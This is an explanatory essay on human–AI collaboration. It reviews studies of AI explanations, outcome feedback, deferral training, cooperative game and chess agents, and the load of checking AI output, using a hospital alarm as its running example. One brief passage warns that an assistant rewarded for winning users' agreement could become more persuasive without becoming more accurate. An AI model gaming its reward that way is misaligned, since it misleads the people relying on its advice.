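Another possibility is that experiments end before people have learned how to use the explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and recorded what chances participants had to learn. The typical study had one session, 30 decisions and no practice. It also gave no outcome feedback, so participants never found out which of their decisions were right.

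Nurses in such a study could see the mark thirty times without discovering that 18 in 20 marked alarms are false. Only 10 of the 74 studies included any condition with feedback. Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without it, and found the largest difference among systems that gave explanations:

| Systems with explanations | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
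| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so the evidence that this combination produces synergy is weak. The evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with a loss is much stronger. The effects of explanations with and without feedback differed by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback did not seem to matter when systems gave no explanations.

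None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may therefore have differed in some other way, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original study's other variables in turn and found the same pattern, but they could adjust only for recorded differences.

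In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, but the explanations still did not improve their accuracy. This counts against the idea that feedback is enough to make explanations useful. However, participants made only 20 decisions after a short practice. A persuasive paragraph about a student may also contain nothing that helps a reader predict when the AI will be wrong, in which case feedback could not teach participants to use the explanations to spot errors.

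Nurses can easily be given feedback on past cases because the hospital has the records. On the ward, feedback may come hours later and be unclear. If a nurse calls a doctor and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the alarm may have been false. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn much less from late or noisy feedback. Nurses might therefore learn more about the mark from a practice session with old cases than from months of using it.

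### Whether the tasks gave explanations a chance

Hullman and colleagues suspected that some experiments fail because the explanation could hardly have helped with the task. Cohen and colleagues provide some support for the broader point that the task matters. They ran two further studies in which the AI was right on six questions out of ten. One used visual puzzles like those in their first study, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

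On the visual puzzles, people working without the AI were right 24.6% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant.

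On the logic questions, the same kind of explanation made a large difference:

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

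Readers of the language model's explanations followed right advice more often and corrected more of the wrong advice, which is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations only persuade. They also did better than the AI, which scored 60%. The study had only 20 people in each group and did not test anyone without AI, so it cannot establish that people and the AI do better together than either does alone. Readers also left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

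Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people rely on AI more appropriately when they can verify its claims themselves, which may explain the difference between the tasks. Readers can compare each step of an argument about a logic question with the question's wording, whereas a written description of an abstract pattern is harder to check. But the experts' explanations of the logic questions should have been checkable too, and they helped much less, so verifiability is probably only part of the explanation.

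If the hospital's trial includes both messages that a nurse can check against the chart and vaguer ones, such as "the overall pattern suggests deterioration", the hospital should analyse the two kinds separately.

### Trials with clinicians

In most of the trials with clinicians, most of the improvement came from the AI's answer rather than the explanation, even though clinicians know more about their work than online volunteers know about used cars. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the image with earlier scans, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant.

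Some of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations than without. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so they would have done better to accept its estimates. They may have been at a disadvantage because they were judging by eye, which is not how they normally date a pregnancy.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, rated only eight of them (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when shown the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when also shown a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

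Explanations have sometimes produced a clearer benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, reports that accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% when the AI gave no explanations to 82.7% when it did. But 20 of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations, while 34 improved and 22 stayed the same.

AI advice may do the most harm to skilled people's decisions. In a *Reply to* comments by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the team behind the 2024 melanoma study confirmed that its best clinicians had made 26 wrong diagnoses without AI and 38 with it. Explanations did slightly reduce another kind of error. Of the 359 cases in which the AI was right and the clinician initially disagreed, clinicians ended up with the wrong diagnosis in 170 when the AI gave no explanation and in 160 when it did.

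*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit for professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

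Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The interval around the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true benefit could be very small. Spitzer and colleagues say accuracy improved because radiologists could better judge whether the AI was right.

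The figures on reliance only partly support this. When the top diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Those who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, but those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not help people catch more errors than a plain answer did. Its advantage over the plain answer came from right diagnoses, which radiologists accepted more often when they saw the reasoning.

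GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every group, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That analysis left out many cases where advice could have made a difference, so it does not show that the reasoning was useless. In the full trial, GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists.

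The hospital could learn why its own mark fell short by adding feedback to the trial. Four groups of nurses would each get a different combination of mark or no mark and feedback or no feedback on each decision, and a fifth group would see marks on random alarms. If the real mark helped only the nurses who got feedback, the hospital should train nurses on old cases before introducing it, and if it failed even with feedback, the hospital should redesign it. If nurses followed unmarked alarms as readily with random marks as with real ones, they would be taking a missing mark as reassurance that the alarm is real, and the screen should show how many unmarked alarms are false.

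## Training machines to work with people

Better displays and more practice may change how nurses decide, but developers can also change the alarm itself. Ordinary training adjusts the alarm's weights to reduce its own errors, without accounting for how anyone will act on its output. To train it to work with a nurse, developers score the result that the nurse and the alarm reach together. This requires a model of what the nurse knows, what she is likely to do next, and which outputs she can follow up correctly.

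### What people need from a team member

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, listed four things that people do when they work together, and asked what a machine would need to do the same:

- They agree to work together, which includes warning the others before dropping out. An alarm with a dead sensor should display a fault, because the nurse will otherwise take its silence as good news.
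- They can predict one another. Pilots of highly automated airliners have sometimes been unable to tell what the flight computer was doing, why, or what it would do next.
- They can direct one another when priorities change. A nurse might need to make the alarm disregard breathing rate for a patient who has just climbed the stairs.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair it when it fails. In one Army exercise, a brigade commander called a member of his staff to make sure he had noticed a change on the shared display, because the display didn't show who had seen it.

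These requirements can conflict with other things developers want. An alarm that adjusted its threshold to each nurse's habits might suit her better, but she would find it harder to learn what sets it off. Klein and colleagues warn that operators may then be reluctant to adapt their behaviour to the machine. The researchers prefer explicit limits that people can set and change without rewriting the software.

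Timing warnings is also difficult. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. When it can no longer compensate, the crew has to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft without warning. Designers usually respond by adding an alert at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound either too early or too late. More frequent messages would keep the crew informed, but reading them takes time, and Klein's team counts limiting that time as a separate requirement.

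They offered the list as a guide for research and did not test whether machines that met it made better partners. They also thought that no machine expected at the time could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make with each other. Language models can now discuss goals with a person, which was far beyond software in 2004, but a model that talks fluently may still fail to signal that a task is beyond its abilities.

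### Deferral

One way to divide work is deferral, in which the system decides some cases itself and hands the others to a person. Let *m*(*x*) be the system's answer for patient *x*, *h*(*x*) the nurse's answer, and *y* the right one. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system hands the patient over and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the *m* and *r* that minimise

E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1{*m*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) × (1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *c*)]

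where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the cost of using the nurse's time. The system's mistakes count only for patients it keeps, and the nurse's only for patients she receives. For any given system, the best rule is to hand over a patient when

P(nurse is right | *x*) − *c* > P(system is right | *x*)

Referring every low-confidence case to the nurse is a cruder rule, because the nurse may judge some of those patients even less accurately than the system would.

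Suppose the hospital has 100 patients and ignores the cost of the nurse's time. On 80 ordinary patients, system A is right 90% of the time and the nurse 80%. On 20 difficult patients, system A is right 60% of the time and the nurse 85%. System B is right 94% of the time on the ordinary patients but only 40% on the difficult ones.

| Who decides | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Right in total |
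|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 64 | 17 | 81 |
| System A alone | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| System A, with the nurse taking the 20 | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| System B alone | 75.2 | 8 | 83.2 |
| System B, with the nurse taking the 20 | 75.2 | 17 | 92.2 |

System B is less accurate than System A but works better with the nurse, because it is weak only on patients whom the nurse handles well. A developer who compared the systems by their own accuracy would choose A, and so would a training procedure that counted only the system's own errors. A procedure that minimised the joint error of the nurse and the system would choose B.

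The system reaches 92.2 only if it recognises all 20 difficult patients. If it recognises only some of them and never refers an ordinary patient by mistake, each correct referral adds 0.25 right decisions with A and 0.45 with B. System B must therefore recognise more than 4 of the 20 to overtake A. Mistaken referrals reduce the gain. If B refers 15 of the 20 and 10 ordinary patients, the total falls to about 88.6.

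Difficult cases are hard to recognise because a model can be confident and wrong. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) describes arguing machines, an approach by Fridman and colleagues that runs two independently trained systems and calls in a person when they disagree. This would miss any error that both systems make, such as one they both learned from the same flawed records.

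The calculation also assumes that the nurse is right on 85% of the difficult patients when she sees no others. That figure would probably come from shifts on which she saw everyone. A nurse who no longer assesses ordinary patients may lose her sense of what an ordinary patient looks like, and a run of difficult cases may tire her. If her accuracy on the 20 difficult patients dropped to 70%, system B with the nurse would get 89.2 right. B would also be the worse system on a night when no nurse was free.

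To train such a system, the hospital needs records of what nurses decided without help. If the nurses have worked with the alarm for years, the records contain decisions they made after seeing it. No one reviews the patients the system handles itself, so system B's 4.8 errors among the 80 would go unnoticed until the patients got worse. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues provides little evidence about whether deferral works in practice, because it covered few systems that decided any cases themselves.

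### Agents trained with copies of themselves

In deferral, the nurse and the system work on separate patients. When two partners act on the same task at once, each one's best action depends on what the other does next. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in the same kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it to add 20 points to their shared score.

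Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, even against people who play quite differently from the copies, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In cooperative games, a partner's mistakes hurt the agent as well as the partner. In a competitive example from the paper, the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the human opponent blunders. In a cooperative version, the agent picks the move that would earn 8 points if its partner played the best reply. The human partner does something else, and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

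Self-play can also produce private conventions. Agents trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess.

Carroll and colleagues built an alternative in three steps:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing in five different kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games for each.
2. They trained a network to imitate the players. One half of the recordings produced a practice partner, and the other half produced a separate stand-in for a human player, which they kept for testing.
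3. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, first with copies of itself and then increasingly with the practice partner.

When paired with the simulated human, the self-play agents scored far lower than they did with copies of themselves, and struggled to match a network that simply imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation.

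The recordings suggest why the self-play agents did badly. In one kitchen, the agents used only the top pot, while people used both, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept going round in one direction, repeatedly bumping into the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with a human model was more likely to adapt to the route its partner chose for carrying onions.

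People also learned to work around the self-play agents. In a cramped kitchen, for example, they noticed which route the agent always took and stayed out of its way. This probably explains why the difference shrank with real people, since the simulated human could not adapt. A nurse may likewise adapt to a badly designed alarm, and the team's score would not measure her extra effort.

A poor model of the partner can be worse than none. The researchers also built a planner that chose its moves by predicting the person's next ones. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but with a model learned from different players it got stuck repeating moves that achieved nothing.

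Later work suggests that an agent needs practice with many kinds of partner, including partners with different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient way to score. An agent whose practice partners all made onion soup, though in different ways, spoiled the plan of a person who preferred tomatoes. A hospital system could fail in the same way if its developers assumed that every nurse's only aim was to catch deterioration, because nurses also care for patients who have asked for no further treatment.

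*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained to cope with partners who followed different conventions. Researchers tested this agent and three others with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, although the margin was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). Carroll's team had thought it unlikely that their own agent succeeded merely because practising with an erratic imitation of a person exposed it to more situations, but the success of training with varied partners gives that explanation some support.

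They had also suggested training one agent to work in any kitchen, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens, and reports that the resulting agent coordinates with people better than earlier methods. In its user study, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in random order. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) used a similar design with 40 people. Both designs let researchers compare agents on the same person, which matters with samples this small, but a hospital could not learn from either study how partners adjust to each other over months.

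### Chess partners for weaker players

A strong system may recommend a first step that a weaker partner cannot follow up. For example, chess players often copy a move from a computer program and then find that they can't continue the plan. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build chess programs whose moves a weaker player could continue successfully. They count a strong program's action as interpretable only if a weaker player can find a good way to follow it up, and they don't require an explanation in words.

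The researchers used two forms of chess. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each turn decides whether the strong or the weak partner moves, and the partners cannot confer. In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses which one to move and where. The weak partner was always a program, usually Maia, a network trained to imitate the moves of human players. The version of Maia they used plays like someone at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

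The researchers built three kinds of strong partner:

- The *tree* agent searches ahead using only Maia's own judgments, so its plans consist of moves that a weak player might really make.
- The *expector* simulates the next two turns for every possible result of the coin tosses and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
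- The *attuned* agent is a copy of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing itself. The researchers retrained this copy on games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

Each agent then partnered Maia against a team of Leela and another Maia. The scores count a win as 1 and a draw as ½, so anything above 50% beats Leela's team:

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela at ordinary chess |
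|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% or 4.5%, depending on the version |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents lost heavily to Leela at ordinary chess but beat it as partners. The last row shows that being weak and similar to the partner isn't enough. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability against Leela's 1.16. But its Maia lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia lost 4.21.

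Part of that difference came from the agents setting traps that the opposing Maia fell into. In the tag-team game, the expector scored 62.5% when the researchers altered it to only set traps, and 57.0% when they altered it to only help its partner. In hand and brain, the tree agent had the best score even though its choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse. A hospital ward has no opposing team, so the 57.0% is the fairest guide to what this approach could offer a nurse. That score is still a real gain over Leela, and the gain came entirely from leaving the partner in positions it could handle.

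The benefit also depended on how well the agent's model matched its partner. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with programs that imitated 23 particular people, while its calculations relied on a generic Maia of similar strength. Its median score dropped to 53.3%, though it still clearly won with 18 of the 23. They then replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess program, set to the same level of skill. The expector and the attuned agent each scored only 44%, making them worse partners than Leela. Similarly, a system designed around one ward's nurses may not suit another's, even if both groups make the same number of mistakes.

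No person played in any of these games. Maia imitates human moves, but it doesn't get frustrated, learn its partner's habits, or start to trust the program too much.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The chess agents adapted to a weaker partner by giving up some of their strength. Developers can instead try to bring the person closer to the machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, represented by a list of numbers **v**, and searched for it as follows:

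1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training.
2. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for the **v** with the smallest total size, Σ|*v*ᵢ|, that satisfied **v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*, where **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and rejected sequences. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
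3. They checked whether each concept was teachable. They found positions that illustrated it, took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether each remaining concept was new. They tried to rebuild **v** from patterns in the activations for human games, then from patterns for AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if the second attempt was consistently more accurate. This removed another 27.1%.

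The third step resembles training a prover with a small verifier, because in both cases a weaker network stands in for the person. The fourth step tests novelty only indirectly, because a pattern that is rare in recorded human games could still be familiar to a grandmaster.

The four players, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

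| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports fits 7 of 16.) Together they went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the opponent's king, then withdraws it to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The weakness later makes it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces, even without an immediate attack. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after.

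The evidence that the players learned these particular concepts is fairly weak. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the reported mix of gains and losses implies an error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that nobody attempted the second set of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have been easier, and that the lesson may only have prompted players to look for strange moves. A control group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions would help separate the effect of general prompting from that of learning a specific concept.

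Teaching may also get harder as networks get stronger. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a grandmaster-level chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards ideas foreign to people. It could also mean that the later layers discard information no longer needed for choosing a move.

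A hospital could copy the teaching method without extracting any concepts, by showing nurses past patients whom the system judged correctly and most nurses misjudged. The method suits chess better, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person and further analysis can check its moves. Medical records are a less reliable source of lessons, as the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma shows.

### Assistants in long conversations

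A language-model assistant works with a person over many turns, so its developers also have to choose between scoring the assistant's own output and scoring the joint result. Suppose a nurse asks, "Is the patient in bed 12 getting worse?" If training rewards each reply separately, a confident answer will often score higher than a question. If training rewards the nurse's final decision, the assistant can score higher by first asking whether the patient has chronic lung disease. The reward for a reply would then be the expected quality of the final decision, given the conversation so far.

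Developers need a simulated nurse to estimate that reward before the conversation has finished, and another language model is the obvious choice. But an assistant trained with simulated nurses who always answer fully and never get interrupted may do badly with real ones, as the self-play cooks did with human partners. Developers would also have to score the decision itself, because rewarding the assistant for winning the user's agreement could make it more persuasive without making it right more often.

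### Giving the person an active role

A machine that can defer to its operator, or that has been trained to be a better partner, can still leave her waiting until her input is required. Dettling's team, working on a European project about railways, electricity grids and air traffic, argue that this passive role is part of the problem, because people who only monitor a system lose skill and attention yet remain responsible for decisions they can neither follow nor influence. An explanation may help them understand an output but still leave them able only to approve or reject it.

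Dettling and colleagues propose splitting the machine's work into many small units, which they call primitives, and having people direct them. The operator sets goals and priorities and decides which units to use, and each unit carries out one limited task by itself. A suitable unit has to meet three criteria:

- Its purpose is obvious from its name and context.
- A person can follow the steps from its inputs to its result, even without knowing how the software works inside.
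- It is small enough to understand but large enough to be a meaningful step, so that the operator doesn't have to manage dozens of fragments.

To find such units, developers interview or observe the people who do the job and draw up a hierarchy of goals, tasks and subtasks. They rate each of the smallest subtasks as low, medium or high on the three criteria. If a subtask falls short, they rate the larger task that contains it, and continue until they find units that rate high on all three.

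For a railway controller dealing with a blocked line, "identify the trains affected at this location in the next two hours" is a good unit because the controller can name the inputs, state the rule, and check the list against the timetable. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor unit because it combines several actions and hides the trade-offs between them. Similarly, on the ward, one tool might list every patient whose lactate has risen since the morning, and another might find patients breathing faster than is normal for them. The nurse would decide which lists to request and whom to see first.

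This would keep the nurse using her knowledge of ordinary patients, which deferral might not. But it also gives up much of the benefit of machine learning. Ordinary software can find the affected trains. A learned model might be better than a person at choosing a route through a disrupted network, but this method gives that choice back to the controller. A nurse who had to combine a dozen lists might also miss a pattern that the original alarm would have caught. Even if she understood every unit, she might not foresee the result of using several together.

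Dettling's team have so far published only the criteria and the method. They plan to build primitives and measure performance and acceptance. A fair test would compare three groups of controllers handling the same disruptions: one directing primitives, one approving or rejecting the plans of a single large system, and one working without AI. The researchers should also include some disruptions in which the software fails partway through, because controllers who have been making the strategic decisions all along ought to be better at taking over.

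## Judging whether a system has become too opaque to use

A hospital manager, a regulator or some other judge must eventually decide whether people should use a system. The judge needs to know whether it is intractable to use, meaning that its operators cannot tell in time when it is wrong, cannot correct it, or spend more time or money checking it than it saves. A system may still be usable even if nobody can follow its calculations.

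### Three tests

To test whether nurses notice errors in time, the hospital must set a deadline, such as the moment when a doctor leaves another patient to answer a call. It then measures the share of the system's errors that nurses catch before that deadline. Nurses' error reports are a poor guide because they omit the errors nobody noticed, so someone has to compare a random sample of all the system's outputs with what later happened to the patients.

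A nurse may be able to overturn one wrong output but have no way to stop the same error from recurring. To test whether errors get corrected, the hospital can log those that nurses report and run the same cases through the system a month later. It should also check that other answers haven't got worse. A hospital that rents its model may be unable to change it, but could still pass this test by adding a rule that sends every patient with chronic lung disease straight to a nurse.

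For the cost of checking, let *m* be the minutes a person needs to do the task without the system, *k* the minutes she needs to check one output, and *r* the share of outputs that she rejects and has to redo. The system saves

*m* − *k* − *rm*

minutes per output. If reading a patient's notes takes five minutes, checking the system's recommendation takes three, and the nurse rejects one recommendation in five, the system saves 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 minute. If she rejects two in five, it saves nothing. A system that saves no time may still be worth using if it leads to better decisions, but the hospital would need a trial to show that it does.

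An opaque alarm can pass all three tests. An alarm that sounded so often that nobody had time to respond would fail, even if it used a points list that any nurse could add up in her head.

### Working out the checking load

Suppose the hospital's language model reviews 40 sets of notes an hour, and checking each recommendation takes three minutes. Each hour of the model's output would take two hours to check, so one nurse would fall steadily behind. Two nurses could just keep up if the recommendations arrived evenly. But a busy spell would create a queue that they had no time to clear, so the hospital would probably need a third.

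If the hospital has only one nurse, she can check 20 of the 40 recommendations each hour. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and she picks her 20 at random, about one error an hour goes unread. She would probably catch more by starting with the recommendations the model is least confident in. But a model can be confident and wrong, so she should still pick some at random.

Random checks also let the hospital estimate how often the model is wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, so after 300 checks without an error, the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Those checks take 15 hours. The checks don't show which unread recommendations are wrong, so sampling suits work in which a missed error does little harm or is easy to reverse.

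The other possibility is to make each output quicker to check. A recommendation that cites two readings and links to both on the chart might take one minute to review instead of three, and one nurse could then check all 40 in 40 minutes. The hospital would have to confirm that she still catches as many errors, since she could also finish that quickly by reading carelessly.

### When nobody can say why an output is right

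Jason Matheny joined IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, in 2009. He used to ask its analysts whether they would use a computer model that forecast events such as weapons tests and disease outbreaks. According to Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, the analysts were enthusiastic, as long as they could explain the model to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense. They did not want to suspect that the system was wrong without knowing why or how.

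The analysts were describing a hypothetical tool, and nobody measured whether an explanation would have helped them spot a bad forecast. Still, their condition makes sense for some of the events they deal with. An agency could score hundreds of forecasts of disease outbreaks within a few years, but there are no past cases to score for the article's example, a forecast that North Korea is about to bomb Alaska. If that forecast was wrong, the government might find out only after acting on it. To catch the error in time, analysts would have to examine the evidence behind the forecast, so the system would have to supply some.

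A system can be accurate before anyone knows what it relies on. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, built a model called Pleiades and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. It worked well, but the company could not identify which signals the model was using, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. Goodfire sells tools for interpreting models, and Prima Mente was its customer.

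Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an Alzheimer's classifier trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

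They then built a readable model from 11 measurements of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on methylation and 0.84 for a combination of all the kinds of measurement. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two scores, 0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79, overlap so much that a sample of 25 people is too small to show which model is better. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease.

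The model worked, but its opacity left Prima Mente with thousands of possible signals and no good way to choose which to test in the laboratory. The problem would have been more serious for a clinic using the model on patients, because the staff would not have known what could make it fail. If the model had learned a quirk of how one study handled its blood samples, for example, it could have failed at a clinic that handled them differently. Now that the researchers have identified fragment length as the main signal, a clinic can check whether its procedures affect fragment length.

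### When output grows faster than checking

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that the company accepted fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

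The company was also checking its code differently, so these figures may not show that people can absorb twice as much output without losing quality. Proposed changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes proposed before the mandate, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

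He and colleagues point out that the acceptance rate "says little about quality" once review has become lenient or automated. What happens after acceptance is better evidence. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature, which suggests that quality did not suddenly drop. The study could not rule out defects that take longer to appear, or code that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair.

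The company therefore passed the cost test partly by having people check less. The study did not measure how many errors the automated reviewers catch, so it is unclear whether the company also noticed errors in time.

Mathematicians faced the same problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

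OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

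Errors in OpenAI's 722 AI-generated math manuscripts are easier to correct than to find. OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, but if one specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking the whole set would take about 28 years.

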